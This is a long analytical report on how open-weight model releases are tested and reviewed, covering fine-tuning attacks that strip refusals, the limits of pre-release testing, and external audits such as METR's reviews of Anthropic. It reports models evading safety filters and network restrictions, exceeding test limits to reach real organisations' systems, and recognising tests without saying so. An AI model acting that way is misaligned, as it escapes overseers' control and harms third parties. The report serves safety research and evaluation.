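| Inkling | Thinking Machines, plus four outside organisations | Refusals removed in one of the company's own tests | No |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI and AISI | As released | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | AISI and CAISI | As hosted | No |

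Only gpt-oss-120b, the oldest of these models, had both extra training in dangerous skills and published scores. The models of 2026 are much more capable. In 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete an attack on OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. A year later, an unmodified Kimi K3 completed an attack on a different network. A test like OpenAI's would therefore be more useful for Kimi K3 than it was for gpt-oss.

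### How long safeguards last

Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives changes to the weights. Most safeguards that developers add after the main training have very little tamper resistance, because they suppress dangerous knowledge without removing it. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have used as few as ten unrelated training examples to defeat the best methods for making a model "unlearn" a subject.

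An alternative is to keep the model from learning the subject at all. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and removed documents related to biological threats from the training data for some of them. The strictest filter removed every document containing two or more terms from a list of suspect words, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. A milder filter used a small AI model to identify and keep harmless documents in the final phase. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training and caused no measurable loss in unrelated abilities.

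The researchers then tested the models on biology questions related to weapons but harmless in themselves. They had to fix the test first, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that disrupts a model's internal processing of a harmful subject.

| What the testers did | Models trained on filtered data | Models with circuit breaking only |
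|---|---|---|
| Trained the model further on related biology texts | Held for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) | Gave way much sooner |
| Trained it further on unrelated texts | Held | Failed quickly |
| Supplied a passage containing the answer | Failed | Held |
| Trained it on biology and supplied the passage | Failed | Failed |

Combining the two methods covered more kinds of attack than either alone, but it also failed when testers both trained the model further and supplied the passage. Filtering therefore offers little protection if the dangerous information is easy to find and the model can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues note that in such cases the model may add little to what a person could find with the same search. A capable model might still help a novice understand and apply the results.

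O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that 10,000 steps is enough. Their longest attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour. The attacker in OpenAI's study had a budget of about $1 million. Good training data may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. The 24,453 documents used in these attacks came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and texts with dangerous details would probably be harder to assemble. That expense would deter an amateur but would fit within the budget in OpenAI's study.

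Training data has to be filtered thoroughly. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology-related data in gpt-oss's training, but Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect when they compared the model with o4-mini, a similar model without that reduction. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text. Hacking ability may be just as hard to filter out, because most of gpt-oss's failures in the hacking tests came from poor time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up too early, which developers are trying to correct in all their models.

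The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and much weaker than leading ones. A more capable model might work out from general knowledge what the filter removed, as Thinking Machines also notes. A developer that claims a large model is tamper-resistant should therefore report its own tests. The report should include which alterations the testers tried, how much further training they used, how good their data were and which attempts succeeded.

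### Marginal risk, and how the baseline moves

The case for publishing gpt-oss and Inkling rested largely on the claim that they added little risk beyond that of models already available. If an attacker can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one prevents little harm but still deprives everyone else of its benefits. Wallace and colleagues gave the comparison with existing models more weight than OpenAI had for earlier releases, because the company could do little after publishing the weights.

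The argument depends on what counts as an alternative. A hosted model with the same abilities is not equivalent to one with published weights, because its developer can watch for misuse and block it. Two models with equal test scores can also differ in ways that matter to an attacker, such as cost. AISI estimated that a long hacking run cost about $85 with the hosted models Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A much cheaper model adds some risk even if it can do nothing new, because more people can afford to use it and can try more often.

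A larger problem is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose a developer may publish a model if its altered version scores no more than 5 points above the best open-weight model on a test of dangerous ability. The best existing model scores 40, and society's defences can cope with a score of up to 60. If developers publish six models in turn, each scoring 4 points more than the last, every release follows the rule, but the sixth model scores 64.

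| Release | Score | Increase over the previous model | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 44 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 48 | 4 | 8 |
| Third | 52 | 4 | 12 |
| Fourth | 56 | 4 | 16 |
| Fifth | 60 | 4 | 20 |
| Sixth | 64 | 4 | 24 |

Every release satisfies the rule, but the sixth takes the total beyond what society can handle. A fixed baseline would prevent this, just as EU law compares a modified variety of maize with ordinary maize. If the rule capped scores at 20 points above the original 40, the sixth model would fail.

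Baselines are also uncertain in practice. Kimi K3 scored 32% on the test of browser flaws, 8 points above the 24% that the two institutes reported for GLM-5.2. But two weeks earlier, CAISI had published a score of 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on the same test, which makes the difference nearly 11 points. Under a rule that allowed increases of up to 10 points, Kimi K3 would pass or fail depending on which score the developer used as the baseline. Increases smaller than the margin of error can also go undetected, so each model in a series could look no more dangerous than the last even as the danger grew.

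Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases add up, and ask developers to review their limits periodically. But they also scale testing to how a model compares with the best hosted models, with lighter checks for those well below them. This standard also changes over time. If the best hosted models improve quickly, an open-weight model could be far behind them and still be more dangerous than anything available to the public a year earlier.

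Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, so that a series of releases doesn't gradually reach a dangerous level. OpenAI's two questions cover both, since a model had to stay below a fixed level of capability and add little to what was already available. But a fixed limit works only if every developer respects it. Once one company publishes a model above the limit, a second company that holds back an equivalent model no longer protects anyone from that ability. The first open-weight model to cross such a limit therefore deserves the most demanding tests. Marginal risk is a better guide for later models that the developer has shown only match the first.

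### Counting the benefits

An assessment that lists only risks will always favour keeping a model closed. Tse and colleagues begin their framework with the benefits of open weights, and cite Bengio and colleagues for the view that these benefits may outweigh the added risk. This is plausible for most models, because they can't do anything very dangerous, even if someone alters them, and many people can put them to good use.

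Publishing weights also has safety benefits. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims, look for hidden flaws and study how the model works internally. Thinking Machines argues that people know how shallow refusals are only because researchers could examine open weights. Defenders also build on open models. The winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws, and OpenAI turned gpt-oss into models that help other developers screen harmful content.

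Open weights also make users less dependent on AI providers. AISI points out that a provider can't change or withdraw a model that an organisation runs itself, so a hospital or laboratory can rely on it for years. Smaller companies can compete without paying to train a model from scratch, and countries without large AI companies have more say in how they use the technology.

The size of these benefits is uncertain. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effects of advanced open-weight models, and turned to related fields instead. They cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. Most such software can't help anyone make a weapon, so that figure is of little use in deciding whether to publish a particular advanced model.

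A developer should measure benefits against the same baseline as risks. If a model adds little risk because people can already download equally capable ones, it may add little benefit for the same reason. It could still be worth publishing if the developer can identify a specific advantage, such as lower cost, support for a neglected language, the ability to run on ordinary computers or a more permissive licence. Some of these advantages also help attackers, so the developer should count them as both benefits and risks.

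The developer should also ask which benefits require public weights. Thinking Machines claims that hosted fine-tuning, in which customers adapt a model that stays on the company's servers, provides most of the benefits of openness with less risk. The company sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in this claim. Hosted fine-tuning would suit a business that wants a customised assistant, but not a hospital that can't send patient records to another company or a researcher who needs to examine the model's internal workings.

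## How should the evidence be set out and checked?

After testing a model, a developer still has to explain why the results justify publishing the weights, in a format that others can check. One such format is the safety case, which engineers in fields such as nuclear power and rail used long before AI developers did.

### From evidence to a claim

A safety case starts with a claim about one use of a system, such as "publishing this model's weights will not give novices significant help in making a biological weapon". The developer keeps breaking the claim into smaller ones that together would make it true, until evidence such as a test result can support each one directly. The developer also gives an argument for why each piece of evidence supports its claim. For example, if a model does badly on a test about laboratory problems, the developer might argue that a novice couldn't rely on its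 advice in a real laboratory. That argument assumes that the test questions resemble real problems and that the testers got the model to perform as well as it could.

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, uses a similar structure in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). It makes eight main claims about misalignment, which means that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. One is that Anthropic has considered the right dangers, and another is that its models are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. It supports this second claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, an examination of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Anthropic thinks that each of these makes such a flaw "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very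 unlikely".

Several weak pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose each of four checks would miss a serious flaw one time in five. If the checks are independent, all four would miss it only once in 625 times, but if they always fail together, all four would miss it one time in five. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could undermine several checks at once.

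### A sample case for an open-weight model

Larch is an invented open-weight model. Its developer claims that publishing the weights would not give novices meaningfully more help in making a known biological weapon than they can already get. All the figures in this outline are invented too.

| Entry | What the developer claims | Evidence | Accepted test or judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Even altered versions of Larch are worse than experts at solving laboratory problems | Testers removed the refusals and trained Larch further on biology. It scored 31%, give or take 3 points. Experts score 40% and the best existing open-weight model 30% | Widely used tests exist, but which score is dangerous is a judgement |
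| Safeguard durability | Outsiders can't cheaply restore the knowledge that the developer filtered out of the training data | The filtering held through 10,000 steps of further training but failed when testers supplied relevant documents | Mostly judgement: researchers have published methods, but nobody has settled how strong the attack must be |
| Expected spread | 500,000 to 2 million downloads and 500 to 3,000 derivatives in the first year | Counts for the developer's two previous models | Judgement |
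| Means of correction | The developer can remove its own pages within an hour, and the main hosting sites will remove exact copies within a day | A rehearsal with two hosting sites | A rehearsal can test the speed of removal, but nothing can test whether private copies are gone |
| Remaining doubt | There is a 5% chance that someone will bring Larch up to expert level within two years | Estimates from five specialists, ranging from 1% to 20% | Judgement |

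The developer doesn't rely on Larch's refusals, because testers removed them in an afternoon. It can't rely much on its means of correction either, since private copies would remain. The case therefore depends mainly on the capability entry.

### How a reviewer attacks the case

A reviewer looks for a way all the evidence could be accurate and the main claim still false. For example, Larch scores 9 points below the experts. If better software and training methods add 5 points a year to the score people can get from the same weights, the gap will close in less than two years, while copies of the weights will still exist. The developer would then have to explain why it put the chance of this at only 5% when one of its own specialists said 20%.

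Reviewers can also dispute the evidence or point out a danger that the developer overlooked. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, did both when it reviewed part of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026. Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6, and any weaker one, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely, which Anthropic had not accounted for in its argument.

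METR still agreed with the conclusion, because further evidence had appeared since the model's release, including results from METR's own tests. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Someone deciding whether to allow an open-weight release couldn't wait for evidence that appears after the release, so a poorly supported case should count against the release even if its conclusion later proves correct.

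Some judgements are easy to mistake for technical details. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI counting refusals as successes when it tested the abilities of its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI preferred to overestimate the model's abilities rather than miss one. Under that rule, gpt-oss-120b, which scored zero in biology because of its refusals, would have scored close to full marks. Martino Lena proposes that the EU's AI Office publish a list of the points at which developers make such choices, so that each developer has to explain its own choices.

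In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that safety cases are the right priority for the risk of people losing control of AI systems. Companies' claims about this risk are too vague to verify or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure it. Cotra would rather have outside investigators form their own hypotheses, gather evidence and publish as much of it as possible. This objection is weaker for a claim like the one about Larch, which testers could disprove by building a version that outscores the experts. But a neat structure can make a safety case look stronger than its evidence, and four of Larch's five entries rest largely on judgement.

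### What outsiders need to know about a test

An outsider can't judge the capability entry from the score alone. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives 28 criteria, in six groups, for what developers should report about tests of chemical and biological abilities. To develop them, McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society.

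| Group | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | Which ability and threat the test concerns, which results would raise or settle concern, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test and scoring | The number and type of questions, who or what graded the answers, and how the testers checked the grading |
| Drawing out abilities | The exact version of the model, the safeguards that were switched on, and the techniques used to get its best performance |
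| Results | Typical or best scores, the margin of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Comparison | How human experts scored and how the testers recruited them, or why another comparison is better |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would disprove it, predictions about future performance, the time allowed for studying the results before release, and any notable disagreements |

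Small omissions from a report can hide large differences between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's report on o3. OpenAI used a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer from several. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress. In the harder format that the test's makers recommend, where the model has to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

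In its report, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the others. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, so that comparison somewhat favours the model. Even so, someone who read only Google's report would have learned that Gemini was improving but not that it rivalled experts.

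To repeat a test, an outsider needs the questions, the scoring method, the exact model, and the settings and tools that the testers used. Government institutes have also agreed, in guidance that UK AISI summarises, that evaluators should make settings and scoring comparable across tests. McCaslin and colleagues concede that even a very detailed report may not be enough, because developers often use private tests or unreleased versions of a model. Releasing the weights partly solves this problem, because anyone can then download the model and test it. But outsiders can do this only after the release is irreversible, unless the developer shares the weights with them earlier.

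Some details would help an attacker, such as a question that reveals a key step in making a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer leave these out, show them to an independent body such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that body. Regulators could use the same arrangement for the weak points in Larch's filtering.

STREAM measures how well a developer describes a test, not how good the test is. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a common format for presenting test results and warns that developers may pass off complete paperwork as proof of rigorous testing. European chemical regulators had the same problem when they accepted complete dossiers and later found that much of the data in them did not meet the legal requirements.

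### How much developers report

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. Of the 23 criteria they counted, eight were fully met by at least one report and another eight were partly met. No report met the other seven. None gave a sample question, described in full how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or specified what would disprove its conclusions.

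| Report | Criteria at least partly met for its best-described test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

The totals differ because some criteria don't apply to every test. All three reports predate STREAM, so the scores show what developers chose to disclose rather than whether they followed the standard. Some other companies had published either no report on their leading model or too little about biology for Reed and colleagues to compare.

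Reports can also come late. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its first model card about three weeks later. xAI launched Grok 4 that July and took about six weeks to publish a model card. These two cases don't show how common such delays are.

More recent grades suggest that reporting is weakest among companies that regularly publish weights. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine developers on evidence available by 3 June. In risk assessment, which includes testing for dangerous abilities, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. Z.AI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, which all publish open-weight models, each got an F. The institute found that Z.AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published a safety framework, although Z.AI has since written one with Concordia AI for open-weight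 models.

The grades partly reflect how much each company told the institute. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer its survey, and Chinese companies submit some test results to their regulator privately. Someone deciding whether to download a model therefore can't tell from a low grade whether the company did little testing or kept the results to itself.

Even developers with a framework may leave out the most important point for open weights, which is how their assessments allow for improvements made after training. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the Emirati company G42 0% for describing this. Larch's case has the same weakness, since a small yearly gain would overturn its conclusion.

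Regulators have trouble comparing reports too. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 study by the research organisation GovAI, found that developers report these risks using different methods, comparisons and formats, so the EU's AI Office can't easily tell which model is riskier. Developers mostly test the standard public version of a model and pay less consistent attention to others, such as versions for trusted customers. The office also has little information about what developers do when a worrying result appears, before or after release.

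GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model helps people with biological tasks. It also recommends that developers publish tests of how well their safeguards withstand misuse, and say in advance how they would respond to each level of dangerous ability. The last recommendation would be especially useful before the release of an open-weight model, because the developer would have few possible responses after publishing the weights. Larch's developer, for instance, could commit to withholding the weights if any altered version scored above 37%.

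### What METR found in Anthropic's risk report

In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It examined the claim in Anthropic's August report that, as of July, the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

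A case for release that depends on the model's limited ability gets weaker as new models become more capable. If the model is open-weight, the case can also weaken without a new release, as other people improve the model they already have.

The reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models, one of the main protections, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

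Withheld material also mattered in the section on automated research. Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July but thought that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

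METR worked under different terms in the two reviews. For the October review, METR's staff saw little beyond the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they saw far more, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to state that they depended on missing evidence, so readers got a better-informed verdict but could check less of it.

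### Who should check the evidence

The developer's staff, an outside evaluator and a government team each have different strengths.

| Who checks | Access | Independence | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | Everything, from the start of training | None, because their employer gains from the release | Secrets stay inside the company, but outsiders see only what it publishes |
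| An outside evaluator | Whatever the developer agrees to | Depends on who pays, on personal ties and on whether the developer can end the arrangement | A contract usually settles what the evaluator may publish |
| A government team | Whatever the law or a voluntary agreement provides | Free of the developer's money, but open to political pressure | Can use classified information, but may publish little |

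Even with complete access, a developer can miss its own mistakes. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters that the company had not noticed. Anthropic also searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three in which its models had broken into real companies' systems. The search missed a fourth. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it came to light after staff gathered records to share with METR. The prospect of an outside review improved the company's own checking before the reviewers had found anything.

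Outside evaluators can get nearly as much access as a developer has. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their findings. A month earlier, SE Gyges (2026) had objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, has only authority that Anthropic can revoke, and isn't truly independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

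METR has published unwelcome findings in its reviews despite these ties. The point about authority is harder to answer, because a developer can release a model even after an evaluator reports that the case for release is inadequate.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose ways to make outside evaluators more independent. Evaluators would disclose their financial relationships and work on standard terms, so that companies couldn't shop around for a lenient evaluator. People would have to wait before moving between a developer and an evaluator. Brundage and colleagues also want alternatives to the usual arrangement, in which the company being evaluated pays. The evaluator could give the full findings to the company's board, and sometimes to a regulator, and publish a shorter version.

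Brundage and colleagues also define four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much a favourable report means. At the lowest level, evaluators rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they can rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues think the best current practice reaches only the lowest level, and that the top two aren't yet feasible.

Government teams don't rely on fees from developers, but they may still need a developer's permission to test a model. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with the model's hacking safeguards switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI published its own report on the incident in August. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic later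 gave AISI no access to Mythos 5.1 before releasing it. AISI and its American counterpart could test GLM-5.2 without Z.AI's permission, but only because the company had already published the weights.

Since August, the EU's AI Office has had legal powers to demand documents and run its own evaluations. It is also deciding who counts as a qualified outside evaluator, because the Code of Practice relies on them. In July it presented a draft scoring system to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says evaluators should know the relevant field, be skilled at testing models, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The experts broadly welcomed the proposal but raised questions about how to score independence. The office published its response in October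 and may still change its position.

For open-weight models, the office could also require the evaluator to have the skill and computing power to retrain the model. Expertise in biology and complete independence would not make up for lacking either the skill or the computing power.

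## How much can testing before release establish?

Even a fully independent evaluator with complete access has limited time. Testers might run a model 10,000 times before release, while users may run it 100 million times a day afterwards and spend years finding ways to make it do more. The model may also behave differently when nobody is testing it.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it. It gets through one trial without failing with probability 1 − p, and through n independent trials with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

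(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, solves the equation by taking logarithms. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, n trials would produce no failures less than one time in twenty.

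*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom claimed that their keyhole operations had no deaths or complications. By this rule, a drug trial with no deaths among 3,000 patients can't rule out a side effect that kills one patient in 2,000.

A model that passes 10,000 trials could still fail 3 times in every 10,000 uses. At 100 million uses a day, that would be 30,000 failures a day.

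| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day still possible at 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

Keeping the limit below one failure a day therefore takes about 300 million trials without a failure. At one cent each, they would cost $3 million. A large developer could afford that many trials if a computer can mark the answers, but not if experts have to read them.

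The true rate may be below the upper limit, or even zero. But developers have found failures this rare. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5, when used inside the company, occasionally tried to get round safety filters or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to access a service illegitimately. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored. If the rate were exactly 0.01%, a test of 1,000 runs would miss the behaviour 90% of the time, and a test of 10,000 runs 37% of the time.

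The developer of an open-weight model can't convert a failure rate into a total number of failures, because it can't count how often people run the model.

### When the rule of three breaks down

The rule requires independent trials with two possible outcomes and a constant probability of failure, according to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook. Ten thousand slight variations on one question are not 10,000 independent trials. Most importantly, the trials have to resemble real use. Attackers repeat and reword a request until something works, rather than choosing requests at random.

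Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models, without any tricks to get round refusals. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they sampled one answer per request, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when they sampled 10,000. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

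Another AI model then reworded each request in 25 ways, without trying to make it more effective. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about 1 in 7 million with the original wording and 1 in 700 with the worst rewording. Picking the worst of 25 exaggerates the typical effect of rewording, but an attacker would also pick the wording that worked best.

Angell and colleagues also offer a more efficient way to measure rare failures. They alter the internal signals of a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, collect its answers, and weight each harmful one by how likely the original model is to produce it compared with the copy. Suppose 50 of the copy's 500 answers are harmful, and the original is a thousandth as likely to produce each of them. The estimated rate for the original is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. In their experiments,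 the method matched direct counting with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights and relies on an AI judge to recognise harmful answers. It also estimates the risk only for requests that the testers thought to include.

### Forecasting the worst case

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures on untested requests. For each request in a small test, they measure the probability p that the model gives a particular harmful answer, which can be above zero even if the model has refused every time so far. They keep the ten highest probabilities and convert each into a score, −log(−log p). Under extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to predict record floods, these scores should rise in a nearly straight line as the logarithm of the number of requests grows. The researchers extend that line to make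 their forecast.

In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks the exponent of the highest probability of a harmful answer by the same proportion. For example, if the worst of 100 requests has a 1 in 10^6 chance of getting a harmful answer and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10^4 chance, the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The forecast is then that it will fall by a third of its current value with each further tenfold increase.

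| Number of requests | Exponent | Highest chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | About 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

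A forecast from ten data points depends heavily on which requests happened to be in the test. To save computing power, the researchers also mostly measured the chance that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, although it could give the same information in many other ways. They never forecast for more than 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. Going from 10,000 tests to a single day with 100 million uses requires a forecast for 10,000 times as many, and a year at that rate requires one for more than a million times as many.

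The method also assumes that test requests come from the same mix as real ones. In one experiment in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of all requests. A test of 44 requests usually contained none, while a simulated deployment of 891 usually contained at least one, so the forecast reflected only the milder requests. Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the method on real chatbot prompts that a filter had marked as toxic. They measured how likely each model was to begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models.

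Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their worst failures become easier to forecast. In their two main experiments, this cut the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60. Without a constraint that kept the training from raising the risk, the forecasts improved but the worst failure became more likely. Anyone who retrains a downloaded model can change how it fails and make the developer's forecast obsolete.

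### Abilities that testers did not bring out

A model that completes a dangerous task in a fair test has the ability, but a model that fails may have it too, because the testers may have used a poor prompt, given it too few tools or stopped too early. Measured ability is therefore a lower bound, and people can raise the model's performance after release without building a new model.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed ways to improve a model after its original training, including better prompts, web browsing, further training and software that helps a model work through a task in steps. They estimated how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same gain. Most of the improvements were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold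 one. With a fivefold gain, a model trained with 10^25 operations could perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25, at least on the tasks the improvement helps with. Further training typically cost less than 1% of the original training.

More recent estimates concern how much computing power a model may use while it works on a task. Testers usually cap this by limiting how many tokens the model can read and write. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the caps for six leading models and let them submit answers repeatedly.

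| Benchmark | Usual cap (tokens) | Raised cap (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

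Models varied widely around the two large averages, and newer models usually scored higher at large budgets. The small gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are less reassuring than they look, because the usual caps for those benchmarks were already high.

The gains are large in hacking, where a model can see whether an attack has worked and try again. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the length of a hacking task by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. When testers raised the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimated length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. No model completed the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network with fewer than 30 million tokens. The institute's estimate of how fast hacking ability grew over the past year was also about 60% higher at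 the higher cap.

Before a developer publishes a model's weights, testers have to allow for methods that don't exist yet. A worst-case modification test uses the best methods available at the time, which raises the lower bound on what the model can be made to do but doesn't establish an upper bound. As computing gets cheaper, ordinary criminals may also be able to afford modifications that only a well-funded group can pay for today.

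### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations and asked which were which. Given one record of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. In each of the three families of hosted models, the newest model did best.

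Models that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted, so other researchers have looked for signs that they do.

| Model | What researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Remarks about being tested | Rose from 20% to 80% during training |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Internal signs in the main behaviour tests | About 29% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Signs of awareness at a high reasoning setting | 41.1% |
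| Six open-weight models (August 2026) | Any hint of awareness in written answers | 0.2% to 6.1% |

The first two figures come from Anthropic, according to Li and colleagues for the first and remio's *Claude Mythos Suspected It Was Being Tested in 29% of Sessions* for the second. The third comes from Apollo Research, according to the news site Forkast. These groups counted different things, so the rates can't be used to rank the models.

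The low rates in the last row may be misleading. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that all six models' internal signals distinguished tests from real conversations, although at least 93.9% of their answers gave no hint of this. Evaluators who only read what a model writes could therefore miss most of its awareness of being tested. In June 2026 Anthropic likewise reported that Claude Mythos 5 did not always put this awareness into words.

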